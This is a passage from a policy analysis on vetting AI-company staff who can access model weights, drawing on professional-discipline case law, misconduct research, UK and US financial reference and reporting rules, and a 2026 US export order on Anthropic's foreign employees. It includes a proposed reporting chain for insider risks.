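The case also showed that contesting such a finding can be expensive. The SRA had claimed £343,957 in costs before the tribunal, a sum the High Court called alarming. According to 2 Hare Court's summary of the ruling, *Beckwith v SRA* (2020), a regulator must run its cases so that people can defend themselves without excessive expense. A partner at a large firm may be able to take that financial risk, but a junior employee probably could not.

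### The Morrison case and its list of factors

California's courts had faced the same problem half a century earlier. In April 1963 Marc Morrison, a secondary school teacher, had a brief and lawful physical relationship with another male teacher. About a year later the other man reported it to the school district's superintendent, and Morrison resigned. In 1966 the State Board of Education revoked his teaching diplomas for immoral and unprofessional conduct, which barred him from teaching in the state's public schools.

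In *Morrison v. State Board of Education* (1969), the California Supreme Court reversed that decision by four votes to three. The majority noted that California law applied similar words to more than half a million people, including barbers, dentists and funeral directors. It did not believe that lawmakers wanted to hold them all to the same standard of probity. Many people think laziness and vanity are immoral, so a literal reading could have exposed almost every teacher in the state to discipline.

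The majority therefore read the words to mean conduct that indicates unfitness to teach. The board could remove a teacher only by showing that keeping him posed "a significant danger of harm" to students, school employees or others affected by his teaching. The court listed matters that the board could consider, and most of them favoured Morrison:

| Factor | Morrison's case |
|---|---|
| Likely harm to students or fellow teachers, and its degree | No evidence of any |
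| Time since the conduct | Three years at the revocation, six at the ruling |
| Type of teaching certificate | Two life diplomas, one of them for teaching "exceptional children" |
| Extenuating or aggravating circumstances | Both men were under severe emotional stress |
| Motive | Neither dishonesty nor viciousness |
| Likelihood of recurrence | The board called no expert, and its own investigator knew of no other incident |
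| Effect of discipline on teachers' constitutional rights | A broad ban might encourage officials to search teachers' private lives |

The factors in the first and sixth rows decided the case. The board had assumed without evidence that a man with this history was a risk to pupils, and the judges refused to speculate themselves. They cited a federal case, Norton v. Macy, in which the government had dismissed a competent employee for homosexual conduct outside working hours, arguing that it might embarrass his agency. The appeal court required an ascertainable effect on the agency's work and found none.

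Justice Sullivan, dissenting, thought the conduct was obviously related to the job. California law required teachers to impress the principles of morality on their pupils, and he considered homosexual acts contrary to the moral standards of Californians. That argument looks wrong today, which supports the majority's point that moral opinion changes with time and place. A company would repeat the board's mistake if it judged staff by whatever its managers currently disapproved of.

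The majority was cautious too. It did not hold that gay people had a right to teach, and it left the board free to reopen the case with better evidence. By then Morrison had been out of his job for more than five years, and an appeal that takes this long does little for the person who brings it, even if it corrects the law.

The California Supreme Court confirmed in *Board of Education v. Jack M.* (1977) that the deciding question is whether the teacher is fit to teach. A later appeal ruling, *San Dieguito Union High School Dist. v. Commission on Professional Competence* (1982, available on Justia), lists seven factors for judging fitness, including notoriety and publicity. Public reaction can therefore count, but as evidence of whether the teacher can still do the job. A teacher lost under this test in the later Crawford case, described by the law firm LCW, when an appeal court upheld a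 finding that the teacher's conduct was immoral in the narrower sense of showing unfitness to teach.

Morrison sets a stricter standard than Beckwith because it requires the decision-maker to have evidence of future harm. It also limits prying before any decision. The majority observed that officials have less reason to inquire into the private lives of competent teachers if most of what they might find could not count against them.

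### Which offences count, and who must report them

A criminal conviction does not automatically make a lawyer unfit to practise. The American Bar Association's Model Rules, a template that most US states follow in regulating lawyers, treat a crime as misconduct if it reflects badly on a lawyer's honesty, trustworthiness or fitness to practise. The official comment on Rule 8.4 lists violence, dishonesty, breach of trust and serious interference with the courts as relevant. It gives adultery, a crime in some states when the association drafted the comment, as an example of an offence with no specific connection to legal work. Repeated minor offences can count together because they may indicate indifference to the law.

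California's supreme court applied similar reasoning to a doctor. Dr Yakov was convicted on nine counts of supplying dangerous drugs without a prescription, and the medical board revoked his certificate. The court upheld a ruling against the revocation. It said that punishment was a matter for the criminal courts, and that the board should consider only how his actions affected the quality of his service to patients.

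Solicitors and doctors in Britain must tell their regulators about any criminal charge, conviction or caution they receive. The Solicitors Regulation Authority's code of conduct, in force since 2019, requires solicitors to report these promptly, subject to the law on old convictions that no longer need disclosure, and to report bankruptcy and similar events. The General Medical Council's *Good Medical Practice*, in the 2024 edition, requires doctors to report charges, convictions and cautions without delay, wherever in the world they occur.

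These reporting duties begin when someone is charged, so the regulator can restrict their practice before any verdict. They are also narrow. A solicitor need not report every affair or unpaid bill to the SRA, and can usually tell whether the rule covers an event. The SL5 draft does not define "foreign contact reporting", so staff lack that certainty about what to report.

A nuclear worker reports an arrest to the plant, whereas a solicitor reports a charge to the body that licenses the whole profession. The solicitor's record therefore stays with her when she changes employer. The people who receive her report work under published rules and have no commercial interest in whether she keeps her job. AI engineers could report only to their own employer, which may be short of engineers or looking for a reason to dismiss one.

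### Does private misconduct predict misconduct at work?

Both grounds for discipline depend partly on an assumption that people who behave badly at home are more likely to behave badly at work. *Personal infidelity and professional conduct in 4 settings* (Griffin, Kruger and Maturana, 2019) tested this assumption using customer records from Ashley Madison, a dating website for married people seeking affairs, which hackers published in 2015. The researchers matched paying customers to professionals by name and credit card address, then compared professionals who had a record of misconduct at work, or faced a fraud lawsuit, with similar professionals who did not.

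| Group | Number | Paid for the website | Comparison group that paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago police officers with serious or repeated complaints | 960 | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| Financial advisers with a misconduct record | 1,319 | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| Defendants in US securities fraud cases, compared with advisers | 613 | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| The same kind of defendants, compared with chief executives and finance chiefs | 569 | 4.0% | 1.8% |

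In each comparison, people in the misconduct group were roughly twice as likely to have paid for the website. Among advisers, the odds of misconduct were 2.2 times as high for paying users as for similar non-users. The police result held when Griffin and colleagues excluded complaints about off-duty behaviour, so problems in officers' private lives do not fully explain it.

A fourth setting was large companies, about 5.6 percent of which faced a shareholder class action or had to correct their accounts in any given year. The figure was about 5.6 percentage points higher when the chief executive or finance chief had used the site. But the sample contained only 47 such chief executives and 48 such finance chiefs, and a lawsuit does not prove that the executive did anything wrong. Use of the site by other senior executives was unrelated to these events.

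Davidson, Dey and Smith (2015), in *Executives' “off-the-job” behavior, corporate culture, and financial reporting risk*, found that chief executives and finance chiefs with a legal record were more likely to commit accounting fraud. These records could include drink-driving, drug offences, domestic violence or traffic violations. Executives who owned expensive cars, boats or houses were not more likely to commit fraud themselves, but their firms had more fraud by other insiders and more accidental errors, which the researchers attribute to looser management.

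Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that background checks were expensive, so their samples were small and contained an unusually high proportion of companies with fraud or errors. They also acknowledge that they could study only misreporting that the authorities had detected, and that executives with certain habits may have been drawn to companies that already had problems. Griffin and colleagues likewise could not fully rule out that companies prone to misconduct choose such executives.

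The two studies are fair evidence that private and professional conduct are connected in large groups, but very weak evidence about a particular person. A screen based on paying for the website would have missed almost 97 percent of the advisers with a misconduct record. It would also have flagged mainly innocent people. If 1 percent of all advisers committed misconduct, about 98 of every 100 paying users would have done nothing wrong at work.

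At the hypothetical AI company with 2,000 staff and two would-be thieves, a screen based on the advisers' figures would flag about 28 harmless employees and have only a 7 percent chance of flagging either thief. Even this estimate assumes that infidelity predicts theft of secrets as well as it predicts complaints from investors. Neither study examined spies or engineers.

Past misconduct at work was a much better predictor than private conduct. Griffin and colleagues cite earlier research in which advisers with past misconduct were five times as likely to commit new misconduct. For an AI company, a candidate's record of evading security rules at a previous job would probably reveal more than details of their marriage, and asking about it would intrude less.

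### What carries over to AI staff

AI engineers need no licence, and no professional body can strike them off. A company that judges their private conduct is acting as an employer, without the public hearing and the right of appeal that Beckwith and Morrison had. The company also has more freedom, because the rights both men relied on limit public authorities and generally do not bind private companies in the same way.

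The fitness ground can still apply, because it depends on the work and not on a licence. A company would ask whether the conduct indicates a significant danger that the person would steal, leak or alter model weights, or give in to someone who wanted them to. Most of the Morrison factors need little change. The company could ask how long ago the conduct occurred, whether it is likely to recur, and what harm the person could do with their present access. Because that harm depends on access, the company could often restrict an engineer's access instead of dismissing them, whereas a licensing board mostly decides whether someone may practise.

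Public confidence is harder to justify as a ground for judging the private conduct of staff with access to model weights. Bingham's house seller hands her money to one solicitor and has to rely on the reputation of solicitors generally. Members of the public don't choose the engineer who maintains a storage system, and few could name one, so any trust they have is in the company.

The public cannot inspect the staff who guard the weights, and a theft could harm people well beyond the company's customers, so the public might reasonably want those staff to have unusually good character. But the studies suggest that respectable private lives would give the public little assurance. Limits on copying, outside audits and published figures on access would give more.

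An employee's scandal can also embarrass a company just before a share sale or a government contract. Avoiding that embarrassment is a commercial interest, and calling it security would make the security rules harder to respect. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran reads Beckwith as distinguishing harm to a person's own reputation from harm to the profession's, and a company can make the same distinction. The case for considering reputation is stronger for a few executives whose work depends on being believed, such as someone who certifies safety reports to a regulator. But if that person lies in private business dealings, the fitness ground already covers it.

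### State laws on conduct outside work

Most US employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason, but some states protect what employees do in their own time. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, the Labor Code lets the labour commissioner take up claims from employees punished for lawful conduct outside working hours and away from their employer's premises.

In Barbee v. Household Automotive Finance (2003), a California appeal court held that these sections of the Labor Code protect only rights that state law already recognises. The employee, who had lost his job over a relationship with a subordinate, lost his claim. Other sections of the Code stop employers from controlling their employees' political activities. California's constitutional right to privacy also binds private companies, so a company would need a good reason to ask intrusive questions.

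Section 201-d of New York's Labor Law instead lists what it protects, including certain political activities, lawful recreation and the lawful use of products such as alcohol and tobacco, all outside working hours and off the employer's premises. A New York appeal court held in 1995 that dating a colleague is not recreation under this law. The law makes an exception for activity that creates a material conflict of interest with the employer's trade secrets or other business interests. An AI company could use that exception against an engineer who advises a competitor at weekends, but not against one simply because it dislikes their hobbies.

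Each state's law protects certain kinds of conduct and leaves the rest to the employer's judgment, however remote from the job, so neither amounts to a nexus test. A company that wants staff to accept questions about their private lives would have to adopt such a test itself.

### Drink-driving, a hidden debt and an unpopular group

Suppose police charge an engineer with drink-driving on a Saturday night. Drink-driving is a crime, so the off-duty laws do not protect him. A solicitor facing the same charge would have to report it to the SRA. A California teacher convicted of the offence would not lose her credential automatically, because the appeal court in Broney v. California Commission on Teacher Credentialing rejected such a rule. According to the law firm Slote Law, the state must apply the Morrison factors and show that she is unfit.

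A single drink-driving offence reveals little about whether the engineer would copy weights. Davidson and colleagues included drink-driving in their measure of legal records, but they combined it with many other offences and studied executives who controlled company accounts. The company could reasonably require him to report the charge but leave his access unchanged. Three convictions in two years would raise concern about impaired judgement, particularly if he can use emergency access alone at night. The company could then remove his emergency access while he gets treatment.

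A gambling debt is harder to judge because the gambling may be legal. The clearance guidelines treat debt as a possible motive for crime, and a hidden debt also makes the debtor vulnerable to blackmail, but the National Research Council's figures on American spies gave little support for financial screening.

How serious a hidden debt is depends largely on whom the employee hid it from. If he hid it from his wife and the company never asked, he has broken no duty to the company, and the main risk is blackmail. If he denied it when the company asked a clear written question, he has lied about something relevant to his access, which is closer to the dishonesty that concerns lawyers' regulators. Punishing the lie is fair only if an honest answer would have been safe. A company should therefore ask only the few people who can copy weights, and tell them beforehand that a debt with a repayment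 plan will not normally cost them their job. The Solicitors Regulation Authority's code is narrower still, since it requires a report only when money trouble reaches bankruptcy or something similar.

The third engineer belongs to a lawful group that most of her colleagues find offensive. Someone posts the membership list online, and several colleagues say they no longer trust her. In Hallinan v. Committee of Bar Examiners (1966), the California Supreme Court ruled that the bar could not refuse an applicant who had a history of fistfights and convictions for minor offences at peace demonstrations and civil rights sit-ins. It found that none of this reflected on his honesty or showed him unfit to practise. The engineer's case is easier because she has broken no law.

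Her colleagues' anger is a kind of popular outcry, which the High Court declined to treat as proof in Beckwith. Her fitness would come into question if the group urged members to take material from their employers, or if she had promised to obey its leaders' instructions about her work. To show this, the company would need evidence about her beyond her name on the list. Her legal protection depends on where she works and what the group does. California's rules on political activity might cover her, but New York's might not, because their definition of such activity centres on candidates, parties and fundraising. If the company removed her access anyway, other employees with unpopular views would learn to hide their memberships, which a recruiter could then threaten to reveal.

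## Duties to notify in financial services

British financial firms must tell a worker's next employer about past misconduct and correct that account if new facts emerge. AI companies have no comparable duty. The British system is a detailed model they could follow, although UK regulators now propose to remove much of it because of its cost.

### Certificates and breach reports

The UK introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime for banks in 2016, when confidence in financial regulation was low after the financial crisis, and later extended it to most other financial firms. National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026) describes the regime's three parts. Senior managers need a regulator's approval before they start work. Firms must certify every year that staff below them whose jobs could do significant harm are "fit and proper". Basic conduct rules apply to almost all staff. The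 regime covers around 139,000 people, according to Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026).

The fitness test mainly covers honesty, integrity and reputation, competence, and financial soundness. Someone with a criminal conviction does not automatically fail. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the main conduct regulator, considers how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened, whether it is relevant to the job and whether the person has reformed. These factors resemble those California's Supreme Court listed for teachers.

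A firm must notify the regulator when it disciplines someone for breaking a conduct rule. Discipline means a formal written warning, a suspension, a dismissal, a cut in pay, or the recovery of pay already awarded. Firms must report breaches by senior managers as soon as practicable, according to the FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026). Firms also have seven working days to update the FCA's public directory when a listed person leaves. CMS's *First phase of Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) reforms go ahead* attributes the short deadline to the risk of fraud.

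A firm has a duty to report discipline only if it decides to discipline someone. If it lets a troublesome employee resign first, it has nothing to report under this rule, though other rules may still require it to tell the regulator. Many firms complain that they must report trivial breaches. They told the government that they did not know what the regulators did with the information, according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). An AI regulator would need to decide how to use reports about individuals before collecting them.

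### References that firms must correct

A firm hiring for a certified or senior job must ask for references from the candidate's current employer and every other employer from the past six years. The FCA's *SYSC 22 Regulatory references* requires each employer to state on a standard form whether it found the person unfit or disciplined them for breaking a conduct rule, and to add anything else it reasonably considers relevant to the person's fitness. The six-year limit does not apply to serious misconduct, though the older an incident is, the less likely it is to count as serious.

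The duty applies however the job ended, and firms may not agree to waive it. An employer therefore cannot promise a clean reference in a settlement to persuade someone to leave. Without this ban, the employer could avoid a dispute and the employee could keep a clean record, while the next employer took the risk. AI companies would have the same incentive to stay silent about an engineer they wanted to leave quietly.

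The FCA normally expects a former employer to provide a reference within four weeks. If the former employer later learns something that would have significantly changed the reference, it must correct it. This duty lasts until six years after the person leaves that employer. The former employer must also make reasonable enquiries about where the person now works, and the firm that received the reference must say whether it still employs the person if asked.

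These corrections mainly serve employers. The former employer does not have to send one to a company that decided against hiring the person. A bank that rejected an applicant because of a mistaken reference may therefore never learn of the mistake, and the applicant may never get the job.

Other rules protect the employee better. References must rest on documented fact, and a firm should not include suspicions. The firm should normally give the employee a chance to respond to an allegation before passing it on, but it does not have to show the employee the reference or include the response. If a breach was out of character and the employee has behaved well since, the firm should say so when it considers the record incomplete without that.

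People who resign during an investigation are the hardest case. Under guidance updated in April 2026, firms should finish investigating before the employee leaves where feasible, but they are not obliged to investigate. If the employee has already left, the firm may report suspected misconduct only once it has verified enough to have reasonable grounds to believe it occurred. OpenAI dismissed Alfozan on the day of his arrest. A British bank that did the same would have needed its own reasonable grounds for any misconduct it reported to his next employer, beyond the prosecutors' allegations, and would normally have had to hear his side.

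### Frensham v FCA

Jon Frensham was an independent financial adviser and the only approved person at his firm. In March 2017 a jury convicted him of attempting to meet a child under 16 after sexual grooming. He had believed he was communicating with a 15-year-old girl, and he committed the offence while on bail after an earlier arrest. The court gave him a 22-month suspended prison sentence.

The FCA decided in 2020 to ban Frensham from financial work. It argued that he had tried to exploit someone vulnerable and might exploit his clients too, and that the public was entitled to expect advisers to have integrity. Frensham replied that the offence involved no client, no money and no dishonesty. *Frensham v FCA* (2021) was the Upper Tribunal's first decision on a ban based on an offence that involved no dishonesty and was unrelated to the person's regulated work.

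The judges applied the Beckwith test, under which private conduct must realistically touch on the person's professional role. They found the FCA's link between the offence and the job "speculative and unconvincing". The FCA had offered no criminological or psychological evidence that someone who commits such an offence is likely, for example, to exploit elderly clients. Frensham had also worked for more than four years after his conviction without any sign that he had mistreated a client, and the FCA had not used its powers to stop him while it considered the case.

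The tribunal found the argument about public confidence stronger, but still thought the FCA needed evidence for it. Many clients had left Frensham after learning of the conviction, but a significant majority had stayed, including some who knew about it. If the case had rested on the conviction alone, the tribunal would probably have asked the FCA to reconsider.

They nevertheless upheld the ban, because of how Frensham had behaved around the offence. He had deliberately ignored his bail conditions, which suggested that he might ignore a regulator's rules. He had also failed to tell the FCA about four matters:

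- his first arrest and the bail conditions;
- his second arrest and his detention before trial;
- a professional body's investigation of him and its refusal to renew a certificate he needed to give advice;
- that body's later decision to expel him.

Frensham said he had considered the first arrest a personal matter and did not believe he had committed a crime. The Upper Tribunal held that this was for the regulator to judge. He also had reason to report his detention because nobody was available to run his firm for several weeks. The judges thought he had kept quiet because he feared the FCA would close the firm.

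The Frensham decision makes a duty to report much more powerful than a rule about private conduct. The FCA showed that Frensham had withheld information it needed, but not that his offence made him a danger to clients. An AI company would likewise find it easier to justify removing an engineer's access for concealing an approach by a foreign government than for having foreign friends.

An employer could abuse a broad reporting duty to punish private conduct that it could not punish directly. The rule in Frensham's case required reports of anything "reasonably material" to his fitness. A worker under such a rule must either guess what the regulator will consider material or report almost everything. The nuclear rule is fairer in this respect because it names the events that must be reported, and AI companies could do the same.

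Frensham's case also shows that collecting information achieves little if nobody acts on it. He wrote to the FCA about his conviction on 1 April 2017 and received no reply. He next heard from the regulator about his authorisation in January 2019, and it did not start formal proceedings until May 2020. The tribunal criticised it for raising the failures to disclose only after that. Frensham's lawyers worked without pay, so another adviser might not have been able to contest the ban.

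### The misconduct rules of September 2026

New rules and guidance on "non-financial misconduct", such as bullying and harassment, took effect on 1 September 2026. The guidance explains when such behaviour breaks the conduct rules and how it affects assessments of a person's fitness for their role (FCA's *PS25/23*, 2025). The conduct rules already covered this behaviour at banks. At other firms they had mostly applied only to regulated financial activities, and the change extends them to non-financial misconduct at about 37,000 of these firms (CMS's *Tackling non-financial misconduct in financial services*). The new rules do not apply to behaviour before 1 September 2026 (Birketts' *FCA final guidance on non-financial misconduct*).

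The law firm DAC Beachcroft explains that the conduct rules do not cover behaviour in a person's private life. Harassing a colleague at work may break the rules. Assaulting a stranger at a weekend party does not, but the employer may still consider the assault when deciding whether the employee is fit and proper. PwC's *FCA finalises guidance on non-financial misconduct* (2025) describes violence, sexual misconduct, dishonesty and repeated disregard for the law as relevant to that decision.

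Private conduct is relevant to fitness if it creates a material risk that the person will fall short of regulatory standards at work. Taylor Wessing's *FCA publishes final guidance in non-financial misconduct* (2026) mentions the risk of repetition, the firm's reputation and consumer confidence as possible factors. Certified staff and senior managers must always tell their firm about some private matters, including insolvency and fraud. Senior managers may also have to tell the FCA about private matters material to their fitness.

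VinciWorks' *Non-financial misconduct* says that firms do not have to monitor employees' social media accounts, and that lawful but controversial views do not in themselves make someone unfit. A post can still count against an employee's fitness if it reveals a material risk, for instance by threatening a colleague. Under this approach, the engineer whose colleagues objected to her lawful membership of an unpopular group would keep her access unless the company found evidence of a risk to her work.

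Firms must still decide what counts as a "material risk." Financial Reporter's *FCA's final guidance on non-financial misconduct* warns that without clear tests, firms may make inconsistent decisions that the regulator later second-guesses. Even so, 95 percent of the 79 respondents to the FCA's consultation asked for the guidance, according to Linklaters' *FCA finalises non-financial misconduct guidance*. Firms may have preferred vague guidance to none, because a firm that misjudges an employee's private conduct risks trouble with both the employee and the FCA.

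Mondaq's *FCA consults on guidance on its new rules on non-financial misconduct* notes that firms must also include serious and substantiated personal misconduct in references. A bank can therefore learn that a previous bank found a candidate had harassed someone, just as it can learn of a finding of fraud.

### The plan to abolish certification

Seven weeks after those rules took effect, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, proposed abolishing the certification part of the regime. Firms would no longer have to certify staff every year or obtain regulatory references for people in previously certified jobs. They would still need references for senior managers, and the conduct rules would remain. The FCA also proposed a higher threshold for reporting breaches (Lewis Silkin's *SM&CR Overhaul Gathers Pace* (2026)).

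Most of the 58 responses to an earlier government consultation supported removing the certification requirement from law. Large firms described doing thousands of assessments a year, and several respondents called the certificate a formality. A small minority argued that certification makes individuals below senior level feel accountable, and that smaller firms might let standards slip without it. Many respondents were firms that bear the cost or trade bodies that represent them, so the majority view is better evidence of how burdensome certification is than of whether it prevents misconduct.

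The FCA estimates that the regime costs firms £434.5 million a year and that its proposals would cut this by about 53 percent. Katten attributes £133 million of the saving to ending certification. That is roughly £960 a year for each of the 139,000 people covered, or more if that number includes senior managers. At that rate, certifying 50 people with access to model weights would cost about £48,000 a year, far less than the salary of one OpenAI engineer. A small scheme would cost more per head to set up, but the British complaint about volume is weak when so few people need checking.

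The regulators appear to have no direct measure of the harm that certification has prevented, since the published case for ending it includes none. The FCA recognises that abolition could introduce risk and is asking whether to keep references or certification for some jobs, according to Macfarlanes' *SMCR Reform* (2026). The consultation closes on 22 January 2027. The change also needs new legislation, and the bill was still in the House of Commons in late November 2026 (UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026)). The duties remain in force until the change takes effect.

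### Forms U4 and U5 in the United States

American brokerage firms report to a central register instead of relying mainly on references. A firm registers a broker by filing Form U4 with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry's self-regulator. The form covers certain criminal charges, regulatory actions, customer complaints and bankruptcies. Firms normally have 30 days to update it after learning of a new event, or 10 days if the event could disqualify the broker by law. When a broker leaves, the firm has 30 days to file Form U5 stating the reason, and must give the broker a copy. Much of this information is public on the BrokerCheck website.

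The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used such records to follow US financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7 percent had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, and 44 percent of them were working in the industry again within a year. Their measure of misconduct included settled customer disputes, which do not prove wrongdoing.

A public record of misconduct evidently does not end every adviser's career, even though advisers who have one are more likely than others to commit misconduct again. Some firms may hire them to give them a fair second chance, while others may care less about their clients. The figures do not distinguish between these reasons or show how many advisers would have found new jobs if the records had been secret.

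### A notification chain for staff with weight access

An AI company could adopt the main parts of these systems for the few people who can copy or alter weights. In the following illustrative chain, the four-week deadline for references comes from British finance, and the other deadlines are suggestions.

| Event | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign government, or someone acting for it, offers a job or money, or asks for confidential information | Employee to the company's vetting team | 1 day |
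| Anyone threatens or blackmails the employee to obtain access | Employee to the vetting team | 1 day |
| A criminal charge that could lead to prison, or insolvency | Employee to the vetting team | 5 working days |
| A paid role with another AI company or an investor in AI | Employee to the vetting team | Before accepting |
| The company finds that the employee deliberately broke a rule protecting the weights | Company to an outside registrar | 5 working days after the finding |
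| The person applies for a job with weight access elsewhere | Old employer to new employer, on request | 4 weeks |
| The company changes or withdraws its finding | Company to the registrar, the employee and every recipient | 5 working days |

Employees would report a short list of events, so they would not have to guess, as Frensham did, what might be material. The list omits foreign friends and family holidays because reports about them would be numerous and rarely useful. The royal's alleged recruitment of Alfozan would be covered if the royal was acting for the Saudi government, which a company would have to establish case by case. Alfozan's role at the venture capital firm would be covered only if the firm invested in AI.

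The vetting team would keep the reports, and an employee's manager would learn only about any change in access. Most reports should never reach another employer. If an engineer promptly reports a bribe offer and a future employer reads about it, the next engineer who receives an offer may keep quiet. A report of a debt with a repayment plan should stay private for the same reason. Only findings of deliberate rule-breaking would go to the registrar and into references. A company that wanted a criminal record check on an applicant would run its own, as the FCA recommends in finance.

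No registrar for AI staff exists, and the authorities that receive AI incident reports keep no files on engineers. Companies could begin with references alone, agreeing by contract to give them to each other and asking an independent body to hear disputes. But the contract would bind only the companies that signed it, so an engineer could avoid having their record passed on by joining a company that had not signed.

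Suppose an engineer wants to finish a job over a weekend and copies part of a model to a machine her company has not approved. The company confirms this from its logs, hears her explanation and suspends her access to weights for six months. It tells the registrar what she copied, that she knew the rule, and that it found no sign she meant to give the files to anyone. When she later applies to a rival company, the rival reads these facts and makes its own decision. It might hire her but require a second person to approve anything she copies.

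Suppose the first company discovers that a colleague had used her account. It should have to correct the record with the registrar and the rival, even if the rival has already rejected her. She should also have seen the original entry before it was sent and been able to attach her own account of events. British financial regulation guarantees her none of these three protections. They would take little work to provide in an industry with so few relevant jobs. An early reply from her might also have led someone to re-examine the logs.

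### When a handful of companies do the hiring

Someone whom a British bank considers unfit can apply to thousands of other financial firms, but an engineer who specialises in training frontier models may have only a few possible employers. Six companies signed the White House accord in September 2026, and if all of them followed one another's judgements, a single adverse finding could end an engineer's career in the field.

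If six companies each wrongly reject 5 percent of trustworthy applicants and judge independently, the chance that all six reject a given trustworthy applicant is about one in 64 million. If the other five copy the first company's verdict, the chance is one in 20. Real companies would never judge fully independently, because an unusual history might worry all of them, but sharing verdicts removes most of the protection of separate judgements.

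Sharing facts does less damage than sharing verdicts. If a new employer learns that someone "copied 40 gigabytes to an unapproved machine", it can assess the incident and design controls for it. It can't assess a warning that the person is "not trustworthy", but has a strong reason to refuse them, since nobody wants to explain later why they hired someone a competitor had warned them about. Firms filling in the British form give both their conclusion about fitness and the facts behind it, but an AI form could leave out the conclusion.

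Records should also expire sooner than in finance. ChatGPT launched in late 2022, so a six-year reference requested today would cover the entire careers of many people who build frontier models. Two or three years might be enough for a careless breach, while a proven attempt to sell weights could stay on file much longer. An employer should be able to request the record only when filling a job with weight access, so that an old breach does not keep someone out of product work or safety research.

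Asking for a reference can harm an applicant, because her current employer learns that she is looking for another job. The FCA accepts that a firm may delay the request if an earlier one would deter someone from applying. AI companies could wait until the candidate has accepted a conditional offer. She would then know which company had asked about her, and if the company withdrew the offer after reading the reference, she would know which record to challenge.

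## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's foreign staff, and the law on screening

On 12 June 2026, a US government letter cut off Anthropic's foreign employees from its two most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The Commerce Department required a licence before the company could release either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own staff. In US export law, the term broadly means anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident, or a protected refugee or asylee. Nobody had accused an employee of wrongdoing. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company understood that officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a technique for getting round Fable 5's safeguards.

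The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all customers because it could not reliably check their nationality in real time. On 26 June, the Commerce Department exempted the company's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

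The letter relied on a law about emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule about items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers it unprecedented to use these grounds against every foreign person regardless of country. The department's guidance of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had also treated remote use of software as falling outside export controls. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. According to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, it dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. The suit therefore produced no ruling on whether the department can do this again.

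The order was a crude way to screen staff. It applied to people based on their immigration status, regardless of their conduct, their contacts or what they could do with the models. It provided no check that an employee could pass to regain access, so Anthropic would have had to apply for a licence. In its statement, the company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

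### Deemed exports and technology control plans

The order extended a much older rule. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the June controls, he specified that companies no longer needed a licence even for a "deemed export" of the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

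A conversation can be a deemed export, and the Commerce Department decides by country whether the release needs a licence. The rule uses the recipient's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so a researcher who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian, even if she has family in Beijing.

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, by Khawam and Schnabel, describes how defence contractors, chip makers and universities have worked under the rule for decades. They write technology control plans, which set out who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

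An AI model can produce controlled information that nobody has stored, so an AI company cannot track all access to such information by logging who opens a file, as a chip maker can. An employee testing whether an unreleased model can help design a weapon, for example, might receive controlled information in the answer. Khawam and Schnabel therefore recommend logging staff prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. Those logs would also record the kind of searches that prosecutors say Alfozan made at OpenAI.

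Some jobs would still need a licence. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé, and the employer must keep that person away from the controlled work until the department decides. Exceptions allow some releases to nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Under the stricter rules for military technology, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. Khawam and Schnabel would keep them out of work designed to elicit weapons information, such as certain tests for chemical or biological risks, but would not bar them from advanced models in general.

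Licensing practice can also change quickly. The Commerce Department granted deemed-export licences for 350 Chinese nationals in 2018, down from 771 the year before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S.-China tech dispute breeds suspicion in Silicon Valley* (2020). An analyst told the newspaper that several companies were already planning to separate Chinese employees from other researchers. Kevin Wolf, a former senior Commerce official, thought the fears premature because the law required narrow controls, but the June 2026 order was not narrow.

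### Screening for contacts instead of nationality

Under section 126.18 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which control military technology, nationality alone does not bar an employee from access to defence articles. The employer may instead rely on a security clearance from the host government, or screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with certain countries. These include regular travel there, continuing contact with the country's agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. The section applies to foreign companies that receive US defence goods, so an American AI company would be adopting the test voluntarily.

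Khawam and Schnabel build on that test and scale the vetting to the harm that a person's access could cause:

| Access | Proposed vetting |
|---|---|
| Most staff | Immigration status and a search of government lists |
| People who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities | A deeper review of substantive contacts |
| The few who can move raw weights or disable safeguards | More rigorous scrutiny |

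For the most sensitive jobs, they suggest adapting the US clearance guidelines (SEAD 4) and adding a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting. The federal government would help, as NSPM-11 allows. This scheme is clearer than the SL5 draft about which contacts matter.

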